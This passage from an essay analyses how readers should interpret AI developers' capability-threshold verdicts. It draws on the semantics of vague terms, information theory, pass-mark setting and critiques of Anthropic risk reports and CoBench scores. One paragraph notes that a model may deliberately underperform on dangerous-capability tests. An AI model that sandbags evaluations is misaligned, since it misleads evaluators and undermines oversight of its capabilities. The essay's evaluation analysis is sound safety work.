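If the developer announces "not crossed", the reader can rule out three of the nine pairs. The multiplier is 1.4 in three of the remaining six, 1.8 in two and 2.2 in one, so the probabilities of these multipliers change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The probabilities of the standards 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The reader should now think the model is probably weaker and the standard probably stricter than she expected, and the two changes in probability are equally large.

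Information theory measures such changes in bits. Halving the number of equally likely possibilities gives one bit, so going from nine pairs to six gives log₂(9/6) = 0.585 bits. To find how much of this is about the model alone, we compare the reader's uncertainty about the multiplier before and after the verdict. Uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values. It fell from 1.585 bits, when the three multipliers were equally likely, to 1.459 bits, so the reader gained 0.126 bits about the model. The same calculation gives 0.126 bits about the standard.

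The remaining 0.333 bits, more than half of the total, concern only the relation between the multiplier and the standard. Learning the standard would now help the reader estimate the multiplier, which it wouldn't have done before the verdict. If the developer revealed that its standard was 1.5, she could conclude that the multiplier was 1.4. If she tested the model herself and found a multiplier of 2.2, she could conclude that the standard was 2.5. Until she learns something like this, she can't do much with these bits.

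In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane gives the example of a supervisor at an apple-sorting plant who tells a new worker that most of the apples there are large. The worker doesn't know how big the apples are or what the supervisor counts as large, and he may not be able to rule out any particular size or standard. But he can rule out certain combinations, such as most apples being under 80 mm across while only those over 80 mm count as large.

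In the nine-pair example, a reader would learn more from "crossed" than from "not crossed" because "crossed" would leave only three pairs. It would provide 1.585 bits in total, with 0.667 about the model, 0.667 about the standard and 0.252 about their relation. In general, people learn more from a reliable assessor's verdict the less they expected it. Someone who had given the verdict a probability of p gets log₂(1/p) bits from it.

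The split can change completely depending on what the reader already knows. If she knows that the standard is 2.0, only the middle column of the table is left, and she can infer from "not crossed" that the multiplier is 1.4 or 1.8. If she knows instead that the multiplier is 2.2, only the bottom row is left, and she can infer from the same verdict that the standard is 2.5.

| What the reader knew before "not crossed" | Total bits | About the model | About the standard | About the relation only |
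|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quantity | 0.585 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.333 |
| The standard is 2.0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0 | 0 |
| The multiplier is 2.2 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |

There is therefore no general answer to whether a verdict is about the model or the standard. The three readers in the table heard the same two words about the same threshold and learned different things from them.

A developer can tell readers more about the model by giving a stronger verdict. On Barker's account of "definitely", "definitely not crossed" would mean that the multiplier is below all three standards. Only a multiplier of 1.4 is that low, so the reader would gain 1.585 bits, all about the model. No multiplier in the example is high enough for "definitely crossed", because even 2.2 is below the strictest standard.

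### An assessor who misses crossings

So far the assessor has always given the correct verdict for the standard in use. Real assessors can miss crossings, for example because their tests don't bring out everything a model can do. Suppose this assessor never says "crossed" when the model hasn't crossed, but says "not crossed" in 60% of the cases where it has.

When such an assessor says "not crossed", the reader has to keep all nine pairs, but she gives less weight to the three in which the model has crossed. Those three now count for 0.6 each and the other six for 1 each, for a total weight of 7.8. The multiplier 1.4 has a weight of 3, so its probability is 3/7.8, or about 0.385. The multiplier 1.8 has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6 and a probability of about 0.333, and 2.2 has a weight of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and a probability of about 0.282.

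These are close to the thirds she started with. She has gained about 0.036 bits in all, a sixteenth of what she would have learned from a reliable assessor. The verdict should lower her probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 33% to 23%. If she wrongly assumes that the assessor is reliable, she will put the probability of the highest multiplier at 0.167 instead of 0.282.

Knowing the standard doesn't solve this problem. If it were known to be 2.0, the three multipliers would have probabilities of 0.385, 0.385 and 0.231, and a strong model would still be a serious possibility. But a "crossed" verdict is as informative from this assessor as from a perfect one, because she gives it only when it is true. She gives it to only 40% of the models that have crossed, so readers may have to wait a long time for one.

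*Vague judgment* (2017) offers one explanation for such errors. In its account, a person who decides whether something is "tall" or "loud" first perceives its size or volume with some random error, then compares the impression with a personal criterion. Random error alone couldn't explain the assessor's 60% miss rate in this example. If her estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, she would miss fewer than half of the models above the standard. The higher rate suggests that something is pushing her estimates down, or that her criterion is stricter than she admits. Outsiders can't tell from a single "not crossed" verdict whether the tests were weak or the criterion was strict.

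### How listeners infer both at once

Barker's rule specifies which possibilities a listener should discard. The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the psychologist Noah Goodman added a theory of why the speaker chose to say anything. They proposed that a listener infers the degree and the standard together by imagining a speaker who wants to be informative and brief.

A textbook chapter, *Fixing free parameters*, works through the theory with the word "expensive". The books in its example cost $2, $6, $10, $14, $18, $22, $26 or $30. Middling prices are the most common, with relative frequencies of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The speaker's cut-off for "expensive" may be any of these prices with equal probability, and she can either call a book expensive or stay silent. The model has three layers:

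1. A literal listener knows the cut-off. On hearing "expensive", he discards every price below it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.
2. A speaker knows the price and the cut-off. She chooses an utterance *u* with a probability proportional to exp(α × (log L(price | *u*, cut-off) − cost(*u*))). Here L is the probability that the literal listener would give to the true price, and α is how strongly she prefers the better option.
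3. A pragmatic listener knows neither the price nor the cut-off. He gives each pair a probability proportional to P(price) × P(cut-off) × the chance that such a speaker would have said what she said.

The chapter sets α at 2, and the cost at 1 for "expensive" and 0 for silence. If the cut-off were $2, every book would count as expensive and the word would be uninformative, so the speaker would use it only about 12% of the time. If the cut-off were $22, she would use it for about 60% of the books that qualify. The pragmatic listener therefore treats her use of the word as evidence against a very low cut-off.

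With these settings, the listener's average estimate of the price rises from $16 to about $21 when he hears "expensive". The most likely cut-off is now $22, with a probability of 17%, while the probability of a $30 cut-off falls below 5% because so few books would meet it. If he had applied Barker's rule and ignored the speaker's reasons, he would have thought $2 the most likely cut-off, since it is compatible with every price.

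Developers often can't stay silent about a threshold. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, must cover every relevant one. Readers can't infer much from a company answering a question it had to answer, so the simpler calculation with nine pairs is probably the better guide for these verdicts. Lassiter and Goodman's theory fits better when a developer volunteers a statement.

The cost term may matter more for verdicts. If the cost of saying "expensive" doubles to 2, the listener's average estimate of the price rises further, to about $24, and his average estimate of the cut-off rises from about $15 to $20, because he assumes that a speaker who uses a costly word has a good reason to. In the theory, cost represents the effort of speaking, but a "crossed" verdict may also commit a developer to new safeguards or delay a release. By analogy, when a verdict has such consequences, readers who hear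 "crossed" should suspect both a more capable model and a stricter standard than they otherwise would.

Some linguists think listeners depend less on this kind of reasoning. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) compares the Bayesian approach with one in which a word's meaning can fix its standard. According to slides for a talk of the same name, this happens when the word's scale has an end. The standard for "empty", "straight" and "flat" is the maximum of the scale, and the standard for "bent" and "open" is the minimum.

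A few capability thresholds contain words that seem to put the standard at the top of a scale. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, for example, mentions "fully automated" AI research. If OpenAI applied "fully" strictly, readers would learn only about the model from a verdict. But people also call a theatre empty when two ushers are inside, and OpenAI might call research fully automated while a few employees still sign off on experiments.

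### Does a company's definition settle the standard?

One objection to this is that a capability threshold is a technical term. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold and can define it however it likes, whereas no one has that authority over the word "tall". Once OpenAI has defined the threshold, a verdict should be purely about the model, just as calling a number prime is purely about the number.

This is correct for any threshold with a published definition that settles every case. Readers of such a threshold are in the same position as the reader who knew that the standard was 2.0. But some definitions are partial. *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane, 2020) quotes an 1896 letter in which the logician Gottlob Frege objected to definitions that decide "only for some cases, not for all" whether a concept applies. Frege considered such concepts meaningless for the purposes of logic. Most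 capability thresholds have definitions of this kind. Even Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration" leaves its assessors to interpret "plausible".

Even a partial definition is useful to readers. Suppose the developer in the nine-pair example adds a footnote that rules out a standard of 2.5. Six pairs are then possible before the verdict and three after "not crossed", so the reader gains exactly one bit. About 0.667 bits of this concern the model, about five times the 0.126 bits she would get without the footnote, and only 0.082 bits concern the standard. She can also rule out a multiplier of 2.2, which she couldn't do without the footnote, even though she still doesn't know which of the other two standards the developer uses.

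A developer might instead have a complete definition that it doesn't publish. For its own assessors, a verdict would then be purely descriptive. For everyone else nothing would have changed, because readers would still have nine pairs to consider. The objection confuses the existence of an exact standard with the reader's knowledge of it. (For the same reason, readers don't need to settle whether vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, as epistemicists believe, before they can learn from a verdict.)

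If anything, a developer's verdicts are a better guide to the standard because the developer controls its own terms. Barker argues in *Negotiating Taste* that two people who agree on John's height but disagree about whether he is tall may have no way to settle it, because neither has any special authority over the word. Even if they surveyed the whole community, one of them could still refuse to give in. A developer does have authority over how it applies its own framework.

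MacFarlane's imagined apple plant is a closer comparison than Barker's party. A supervisor trains a new worker by pointing at apples on a conveyor belt and calling them large, medium or small. The belt has a grid of one-millimetre squares, so the worker can already see exactly how big each apple is and learns nothing about their sizes from her labels. In MacFarlane's view, the supervisor is proposing a plan for how both of them should sort apples from now on, not merely describing how she uses "large". The worker has good reason to accept the plan because she is in charge.

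On this view, as on the contextualist one, a verdict on a well-understood model is partly a decision about where the threshold lies. Readers can use the verdict to rule out possible standards whether they see it as a report or a decision.

Such a decision only partly settles what the standard is. If the supervisor calls an 84 mm apple large, the worker knows that the standard is at most 84 mm. MacFarlane insists that the supervisor has left open whether an 83 mm apple is also large. Likewise, "crossed" means that the standard is no higher than the model's capability, and "not crossed" means that it is higher. Neither verdict settles whether the developer will keep to the same standard for its next model.

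### Can outsiders use an insider's verdict?

Another objection is that Barker's rule describes people in a single conversation who share assumptions and know that they share them. The readers of a system card didn't take part in the assessors' discussions of the model. They haven't seen the unpublished results, and they don't know which interpretations of the threshold the assessors considered and rejected. Lassiter and Goodman's theory has a similar limitation. As Égré (2021) points out in *Comments on “Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention”*, it assumes that the speaker and listener have the same expectations about how heights are distributed.

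Still, people often understand vague remarks without knowing the speaker's standard. In an example from MacFarlane, a chemist and her assistant look at a row of test tubes between 10 and 25 cm high. The chemist says, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." The assistant doesn't know whether she would count a 22 cm tube as tall. Her remark rules out the possibility that only the 22 cm tubes contain acid if her standard is 24 cm, but not if it is 21 cm. Yet the assistant understands her, which he wouldn't if she had used a made-up word such as "snurg".

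Philosophers disagree about what the two of them share here. MacFarlane holds that the chemist's remark constrains the possible facts and the possible standards together, without selecting one standard. Buchanan's *Underspecification and Communication* argues that this account fails despite its virtues. He holds that successful communication requires something the speaker intends to share, which may be a proposition or a change to the state of the conversation. For a verdict, one candidate is the instruction to discard every pair in which the degree reaches the standard. An assessor and an outsider can both follow it, even if they begin with different pairs.

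Two readers can both understand the verdict correctly and still learn different amounts from it. Suppose an outsider was already fairly sure that the model was weak, and gave the three multipliers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. He gave "not crossed" a probability of 5/6, so he gains only 0.263 bits when he hears it, less than half as much as someone who thought all nine pairs equally likely.

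In conversation, people can also adjust to each other. Speakers differ in where they draw the line, and *Threshold adaptation and its time course*, by Xiang, Kennedy and Kramer, investigates whether hearers shift their own thresholds to match a particular speaker. The party guest could have asked the host about a few more people, but someone who reads a system card usually has only one verdict and can't ask for another.

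The objection is much stronger when outsiders don't know what the assessor measured. The assistant didn't know the chemist's standard, but he knew that "tall" was about height. MacFarlane contrasts this with a case where a chemist says "Those test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid" without indicating which ones, and her assistant really is lost. A verdict on whether a model "dramatically accelerates" research could leave readers just as lost if the developer doesn't say whose research it measured, or against what baseline. For example, a model might make a company's programmers 2.2 times as fast but speed up its research as a whole by only 1.4 times, because experiments still take as long to run. A reader who knows only the programmers' figure and hears "not crossed" would conclude that the standard must be 2.5, but it could be as low as 1.5 if the assessor was judging research as a whole.

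## From test scores to a verdict

Assessors can clear up some of this confusion by publishing exactly what they tested and how the model scored. To get from a score to a verdict, they also have to argue that the proxy test is valid, meaning that it tracks the real-world ability named in the threshold, and choose a cut-off score.

Driving tests have the same two gaps. A British examiner watches someone drive for about forty minutes and infers how they will drive alone, at night, in the rain. The examiner also fails anyone who makes more than 15 minor faults. If the government lowered the limit to 12, more people would fail even if nobody drove worse.

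### What "below the cut-off" means

A cut-off score makes a vague threshold precise. If a developer decides that "significantly help" means scoring at least 60% on a set of laboratory questions, anyone who sees the score can check whether the model passed. But a cut-off of 70% might have fitted the same wording equally well.

How much a reader learns from "below the cut-off" therefore depends on how well the developer chose the cut-off. A reader might start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. With a good cut-off, perhaps 10% of the models that have crossed the threshold would score below the cut-off, along with 80% of those that haven't. A score below the cut-off should then lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 5%. If the developer set the cut-off too high, so that half of the models that have crossed the threshold and 95% of the others score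 below it, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody can check which models would have helped someone build a weapon.

Scores can also mislead in either direction. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that a model may have seen the answers in training, which makes it look more capable than it is, or may refuse to answer dangerous questions or deliberately underperform, which makes it look less capable. The report adds that automated tests of scientific knowledge are quick to run but often don't give full insight into a model's abilities. Experiments with people take longer but give better evidence about the real world.

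Developers can avoid setting a new cut-off by comparing a model with an earlier one, a method the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. If the new model does consistently worse on biology tests than a model already judged safe, it is presumably safe too. Anthropic made such a comparison in July 2026, when it described Claude Opus 5's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, which it had assessed a month earlier.

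Comparisons like this are only as reliable as the earlier verdict. Also, if a developer always compares a new model with the one just before it, small differences can add up to a large one, as they did over the hundred checkpoints. Using the same reference model throughout would prevent this.

### When every model gets full marks

Many tests of dangerous capability are deliberately much easier than the threshold itself, because a model that can't finish an afternoon's programming certainly can't run a research programme. As long as models fail such a test, developers can conclude that they haven't crossed the threshold, and the exact cut-off hardly matters.

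Developers learn much less from a high score on an easy test. Suppose research ability is measured from 0 to 100, the threshold is around 80, and every model above 40 gets full marks on the test. A model at 45 and a model at 95 would get the same score. When all new models score near the maximum, the test is saturated. Its results are then no longer evidence that a model is below the threshold, but they aren't evidence that it has crossed the threshold either.

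Anthropic has been in this position for much of 2026. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said it hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability, especially as existing ones saturated. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being, for this reason, "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model than in earlier risk reports.

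Developers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could still learn a lot from the old one. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. Even when accuracy has reached its limit, researchers can check whether models took shortcuts, how reliable they are, whether they cope with unfamiliar problems, and how much people gain from working with them.

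Reliability matters particularly for research. Suppose one model gets each step of a project right 98% of the time and another 99.5%. On most tests they would look equally good. But if a project has 100 steps and any error ruins it, the weaker model finishes 13% of projects and the stronger one 61%. A developer would need many test questions, or much longer tasks, to tell them apart.

### Asking sixteen employees

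In its February report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key fields, and it considered the risk very low. Elsewhere, it claimed only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point, as quoted in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This claim is weaker because a model can be some distance from a threshold without being far from it.

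Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The question METR considers crucial was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic followed up with the other five, who had initially answered differently, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

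One of the five had never said so. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review, published in May, that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate account would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and that one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and left the complaint out of an updated review it published alongside the original.

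A bigger problem is that the survey's own cut-off, 50%, is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. If all fifteen respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 would be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it impossible. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

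METR also criticises Anthropic for following up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But one-sided follow-up can bias a survey even when everyone is honest. Suppose six of the 16 really think a replacement is likely and ten don't, but two people in each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Six people say "likely", four correctly and two by mistake. If the company follows up only with those six, the two who were mistaken correct their answers. The two who wrongly said "unlikely" don't get that chance, so the final count is four instead of six.

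The follow-up also combined two kinds of correction. An employee could change her answer because she had become more pessimistic about the model or because she had originally had an easier threshold in mind. In the second case, she may not have changed her mind about the model, and might still think it could do a less demanding version of the job. Readers would have liked to know that, but they can't learn it from the statement that nobody thought the threshold had been met.

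The survey's framing may also have influenced people. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began by explaining that the results would help rule in or rule out ASL-4, a higher safety level in Anthropic's policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers the framing and the small number of participants minor problems.

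METR is more worried that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work. In a randomised trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The framing of Anthropic's survey would have encouraged people to underrate AI instead, but we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

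Even a perfect survey wouldn't have settled whether the risk was low. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't replace entry-level researchers can't fully automate AI research, and that the risk is therefore low. METR accepts that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research but is unsure that this makes the risk low. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it.

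METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its main reasons were its own evaluations and the fact that people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. If it had had to rely only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. (Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.)

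Readers can therefore be more confident about Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's own evidence would justify, but that confidence doesn't carry over to later verdicts that rest on similar surveys. A verdict issued on the day of release can't draw on months of public use. The internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 may never have any public use, since Anthropic has no current plans to release it.

### CoBench and the 85% mark

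By August, Anthropic had a test that wasn't saturated. CoBench consists of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that its staff have already solved. A model has to diagnose the root cause of each one, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. The blog thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives these scores:

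| | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Mark for full substitution | 85% |

Anthropic treats a score of 85% as the level at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff. All three models score well below that. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Claude can't yet replace Anthropic's researchers but calls 62.8% "remarkably high". He and Anthropic accept the same score, but he cares more about how close the models are to 85% than about whether they have reached it.

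The scores are harder to interpret because Anthropic removed the easier problems. Suppose Mythos Preview could reliably solve half of the original collection, and those were the problems removed. If Model 2 can solve those too, its 62.8% on the remaining half means it can solve about 81% of the whole collection, and the 85% mark corresponds to 92.5%. If Anthropic now removed the problems that Model 2 reliably solves, Model 2's score would fall even though the model hadn't changed. An 85% mark is therefore meaningful only for a particular selection of problems.

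Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. If CoBench had 200 problems (an invented figure), each of these scores would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The 4.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview would then be no reason to think either was better. Other measures can also give a different result. On a general index of capabilities that Anthropic also uses, Model 2 is only about a month's progress ahead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. He guesses that the index underrates the model because Anthropic didn't give it many general skills.

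Diagnosing problems is an important part of research, but researchers also decide which questions are worth asking and notice that something is wrong before anyone has described it as a problem. CoBench includes only problems that somebody has solved, so it can't measure how a model would do on unsolved ones. A model could do very well on CoBench and still be a poor substitute for a researcher. A model with a middling score could also replace researchers by working in a completely different way, though this seems less likely.

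The 85% mark is a prediction about what a future model with that score will be able to do. Anthropic can't have based it on the scores of models that had already replaced its staff, because there aren't any. A mark below 100% is reasonable, since even the best researcher would presumably fail to diagnose some problems from the records available.

Anthropic could support the prediction by giving the same problems to researchers who hadn't worked on them. If they averaged 85%, the mark would at least represent a typical researcher's skill at diagnosis. If they averaged 60%, Model 2 would have matched them, and Anthropic would need another reason for setting the mark so much higher.

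If Model 2 had scored 84%, it would have fallen two correct answers short of the 85% mark on the 200 problems, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Like two neighbouring checkpoints, models at 84% and 85% would almost certainly have been equally useful to Anthropic and equally dangerous.

The result is more informative about Model 2 at its actual score of 62.8% than it would have been at 84%. A score of 62.8% would also be below a mark of 75% or 95%, so a reader who doubts that 85% is right can still accept that the model falls short. A score of 84% would be below a mark of 85% but above one of 83%, so the result would mostly reflect Anthropic's choice of mark. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the developer publishes the score as well as the result.

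### How examiners set pass marks

Schools and professional bodies have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. A score depends on the candidate, but someone else has to decide how much a nurse or a pilot needs to know.

In 1971, the American psychometrician William Angoff described one of the most widely used procedures for setting a pass mark. Each expert on a panel imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score they expect from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark.

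A developer could use the same procedure for a test like CoBench. The borderline candidate would be a model barely good enough to replace the research staff. The table shows invented estimates from three experts for five problems.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Problem 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Problem 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
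| Problem 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| **Expected score** | **4.25 (85%)** | **3.75 (75%)** | **4.75 (95%)** |

The average is 4.25 out of 5, so the pass mark is 85%. But a model that scored 80% would pass by Expert B's standard and fail by the other two experts' standards. A panel with more people like Expert B would have set a lower pass mark for the same test.

Nursing examiners have met many borderline nurses, but nobody has seen a model that can only just replace a research department. Experts would have to guess what would be difficult for such a model. Their experience with human colleagues wouldn't help much, because the model might well fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

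In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), Gene Glass argued that every method he knew of for deriving a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. Experts who imagine a "minimally competent" person are relying on a line that doesn't exist in nature, since competence is a matter of degree. As evidence that the choice of method matters, he cited a case where the same judges used two respectable procedures on the same exam and got pass marks roughly 20 percentage points apart.

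Glass preferred to ask whether performance was going up or down, which doesn't require a pass mark. AI developers can do this too. Anthropic, for example, tracks how quickly its models improve. This works well for research on progress. But a developer that has promised certain safeguards for sufficiently dangerous models has to decide when to introduce them, and it can't decide that just from knowing that scores are rising.

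Michael Kane's *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994) offers a way to defend a pass mark as something chosen rather than discovered. Kane separates the passing score, a number on a particular test, from the performance standard, the level of competence that the score is supposed to represent. Whoever sets the mark then has to defend the claims that the passing score corresponds to the performance standard and that the standard suits the purpose of the decision.

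METR's objections to the February report match these claims quite closely. METR denies that the survey result corresponds to the standard Anthropic had in mind, because employees couldn't give an answer lower than "<50%". It also questions whether full automation is a suitable standard, since research could become dangerously fast without it. Anthropic could fix the survey without answering the second objection.

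Kane also describes the kinds of evidence that can support a pass mark. For the 85% mark on CoBench, evidence about procedure would include who chose it and whether they chose it before seeing the scores. Evidence of consistency would show that a second panel, or the same panel a month later, sets a similar mark. External evidence would come from comparing the mark with something outside the test, such as how human researchers score or how much of their work a high-scoring model actually takes over.

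None of this would prove that 85% is correct and 84% is not. Kane accepts that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. He asks only that people choose it sensibly and can explain it, and critics can then argue about the explanation. Glass is right that the exact number will always be a choice, but some choices are much easier to defend than others. A mark of 20% on CoBench would be absurd if a model with that score clearly couldn't substitute for anyone.

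### Reading a level off a curve

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular sorts test tasks by difficulty, runs a model on each one several times, and plots the success rate at each difficulty level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. Separately, the company works out which capabilities an attacker would need in a particular scenario.

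Here is an invented model:

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 95% | 70% | 30% | 8% | 0% |

Drawing straight lines between these points, the success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty of about 4.9, so that is the model's level.

An advantage of this method is that the level doesn't depend on how many easy tasks the test contains. If the test had equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, this model would solve 50.5% of them. If it had three times as many tasks at difficulties 1 and 2, the model would solve 69.3%. Its level would be 4.9 in both cases. A developer that used such a method for CoBench could remove all the easy problems without changing what the remaining results mean.

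The level depends on the chosen success rate. The same model would be at level 3.5 with a rate of 50% and at about 5.4 with a rate of 5%. If analysts decide that a certain cyberattack needs level 5, the model has crossed the threshold at a chosen rate of 5% but not at 10%.

Irregular sets this rate as part of measuring capability, before considering any particular threat, but the right rate depends on the threat. At difficulty 5 the model succeeds only 8% of the time, which is little use to an attacker with a single chance. An attacker who can try 20 times undetected has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. A 10% rate might be sensible for attacks that defenders would notice at once, and much too high for those that an attacker can repeat undetected. Irregular recommends tailoring threat models to each client, and the success rate could be part of that.

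The method also relies on ordering the tasks correctly. If people find a task hard but models find it easy, the curve may be uneven and cross 10% more than once. The validity gap also remains, because even a carefully measured level on simulated networks is only a proxy for the ability to attack real ones.

### The uneven burden of proof in biology

That gap is wider in biology. Developers can let a model attack a real browser on their own computers, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can't stage a whole biological attack, so they have only partial evidence, such as knowledge tests, harmless laboratory exercises and experts' opinions.

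This makes it harder to declare that a model has crossed the threshold than that it hasn't. An assessor can conclude that it hasn't if there is one stage of the attack at which people would still fail, but to conclude that the model significantly helps with the whole attack, she needs to believe that it helps enough at every stage. If there are five stages and she is 90% sure about each one, she should be only 59% sure about all five, assuming her doubts are independent. There is almost always some stage that nobody has tested properly, so a developer acting in good faith can keep reporting "not crossed" while the evidence builds up.

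But a model that lacks one ability may still enable the threat. Irregular points out that an attacker can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities. A model that can't teach someone a difficult laboratory technique might instead help them find a method that avoids it, or a company that will do the work. If there are three independent routes and an assessor is 90% sure that each is closed, there is still a 27% chance that at least one is open. A careful assessor would then have trouble showing that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, as well as showing that it has. When neither verdict can be proved, the outcome depends on which one the developer treats as the default.

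The Frontier Model Forum describes a test, called a bottleneck assessment, that requires evidence for a reassuring verdict. Experts identify the obstacles that currently prevent most people from causing severe harm, such as a lack of laboratory skills, and then test whether the model removes them. The developer can claim that the risk is low if it shows that the obstacles would remain even if the model were widely available. This is a better argument than pointing to an untested stage, though it depends on the experts having identified the right obstacles.

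In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of a long sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. Assessors don't need to know in advance which steps are the obstacles, but they do need a lot of novices. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, researchers would need more than 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 25 in each group, there is a 47% chance that nobody using that model succeeds, so a trial of that size with no successes should hardly change a reader's mind about whether the model helps.

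Anthropic was fairly open about these difficulties in June 2026. In its system card *claude fable 5*, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers learn more about the model from these two remarks than from the verdict. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same verdict and assessed its chemical and biological risk as no greater than that of Mythos 5. Unless Opus 5 is clearly weaker in biology, readers should be about as unsure of its verdict as they are of the one for Mythos 5.

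## Verdicts given as a precaution

Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons but still declared that it had not. In other cases, developers have declined to say either way, and have announced instead that they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold or that they will treat it as if it had. Readers often take either statement to mean that the model has crossed it.

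### Four different statements

| Statement | What it is about | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "It has crossed" | The model and the standard | The model's degree is below the standard |
| "It has not crossed" | The model and the standard | The model's degree reaches the standard |
| "We cannot rule out that it has crossed" | The developer's evidence | The evidence already excludes a crossing |
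| "We treat it as having crossed" | The developer's actions | The developer does not apply the safeguards |

A developer that had run no tests could truthfully say that it can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. The statement is also true whether the developer thinks the chance of this is 2% or 90%.

A developer that says "We treat it as having crossed" is announcing an action, and outsiders can ask whether the developer carried it out, as critics later did about one of OpenAI's models. A developer could treat a model this way even if it knew the model was harmless, perhaps because running the same safeguards on every model is simpler.

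Neither statement entails anything definite about the model or the standard. In the nine-pair example, "not crossed" eliminated three pairs, but either of these statements would eliminate none. A reader can still tentatively infer that the model is capable, because developers presumably say such things more often about capable models than about weak ones.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the standard

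Suppose a developer takes "significantly help" to mean raising a novice's chance of success by between 5 and 10 percentage points, but hasn't decided where in that range to set the threshold. Early tests suggest that its model adds between 2 and 20 points, so the developer can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold. It then runs a very large trial and finds that the model adds almost exactly 7 points. The developer still can't rule out a crossing, because 7 points is enough on some readings of the threshold and too little on others. A second trial would give 7 again, so the developer has to choose a reading.

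The trial would have settled the matter if it had found a rise of 3 points, which is too small on every reading of the standard, or 15 points, which is large enough on every reading. But when the true figure is in the middle, testing removes the doubt about the model but not about what the standard requires, so the developer would describe its position in the same words before and after the trial.

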